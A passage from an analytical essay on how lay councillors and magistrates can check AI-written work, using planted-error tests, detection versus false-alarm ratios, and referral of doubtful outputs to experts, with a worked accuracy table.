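Expert audits cover method and omissions, but they cost much more. If a hydrologist needs three days per report, auditing 30 past reports would take 90 working days. Thirty councils could share the cost by each paying for one report. The result would still be rough, since three serious errors in 30 reports would mean a true error rate between about 3% and 26%. But it would give the councils real errors to use in tests and an estimate of p, which they need to know whether their own checks are worth making.

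Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes less effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed, and it requires a useful first answer. Suppose a councillor would be right 55% of the time on a yes/no question about flood risk, and the AI is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 46% of questions, and the AI will be right in 94% of those disagreements. The councillor's first answer would be more useful on questions they know about, such as what the report ought to cover or how much risk the town should accept.

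### Planting errors

Airport X-ray screening offers one way to test a checker. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. The airport learns how many of these fake threats each screener catches, and the screener sees more threats than real luggage would contain.

Suppose a council or court service does the same with AI-written work. A checker reads 1,000 outputs, of which 40 contain planted errors and 960 are sound. The checker catches 18 of the 40, a detection rate of 45%, and wrongly rejects 48 of the 960, a false alarm rate of 5%, so the detection rate is nine times the false alarm rate.

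To improve on an AI that is right 85% of the time, a checker's detection rate must be more than 5.7 times its false alarm rate, and this checker meets that requirement. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be above 19, and the checker falls well short. It can improve only on AIs that are right less than 90% of the time. Because the test used only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from roughly 30% to 60%. If the false alarm rate really is 5%, that range puts the limit between 86% and 92%, which doesn't change the conclusion for either AI.

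At half an hour per output, this test would take one person 500 hours. Fifty magistrates could instead read 20 files each, in ten hours apiece, but the result would describe the group rather than any one magistrate. The files would have to come from practice or closed cases, since nobody should plant errors in the file of an open case.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Lay people notice mistyped digits far more often than broken rules, so a test full of typing mistakes would give everyone too high a score. People may also be more alert during a test, especially if errors are more common than in ordinary work.

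### Referring instead of replacing

All of this assumes that the lay checker's verdict replaces the AI's answer. The result changes if the checker can only refer a doubtful output to an expert, who decides. A false alarm then takes some of the expert's time but usually leaves the right answer in place.

If the expert rejects a share H of the wrong outputs they receive and a share F of the right ones, review improves accuracy when

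(h/f) × (H/F) > p/(1 − p)

If the expert catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound work, close to what the advanced radiology trainees achieved, the expert's ratio is also 9. Neither person alone could improve on an AI that is right 95% of the time, but together they have a ratio of 81, which is enough to improve on an AI that is right almost 99% of the time.

The table applies this to 4,000 yes/no outputs from the 95% accurate AI, 200 of which are wrong. In one row, the checker refers more freely, sending on 20% of sound outputs instead of 5%. On the usual assumption of two bell curves, that would raise the detection rate from 45% to about 75%.

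| Arrangement | Outputs the expert reads | Errors missed | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 200 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Lay checker's verdict replaces the AI's | 0 | 110 | 190 | 92.5% |
| Expert reviews everything | 4,000 | 20 | 380 | 90.0% |
| Lay checker refers doubtful outputs | 280 | 119 | 19 | 96.6% |
| Lay checker refers more freely | 910 | 65 | 76 | 96.5% |

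Sending everything to the expert gives the worst accuracy, because the expert sees 3,800 sound outputs and wrongly rejects a tenth of them. The lay checker helps mainly by keeping most of the sound work away from the expert. Referring more outputs to the expert hardly changes the accuracy and more than triples the expert's reading, but it nearly halves the missed errors. That would be worth the extra reading if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a flood wall.

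The formula assumes that the expert's mistakes are independent of the lay checker's. In practice, both may distrust the same odd-looking but sound reports, and knowing that somebody has already raised a doubt may influence the expert. But the arrangement would still beat accepting everything even if the expert wrongly rejected up to 42% of the sound reports among the 280 referrals.

Someone also has to find and pay the expert. A council can postpone a vote in the meantime, but if magistrates adjourn a case for an expert's report, the defendant may wait in custody.

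When the lay checker refers doubtful outputs to the expert, 119 errors still get through. Of these, 110 are in outputs the checker accepted, which are not sent to the expert. The checker accepted 3,720 outputs in total, so if the expert audited 100 of them at random, that sample would contain about three of the errors on average.
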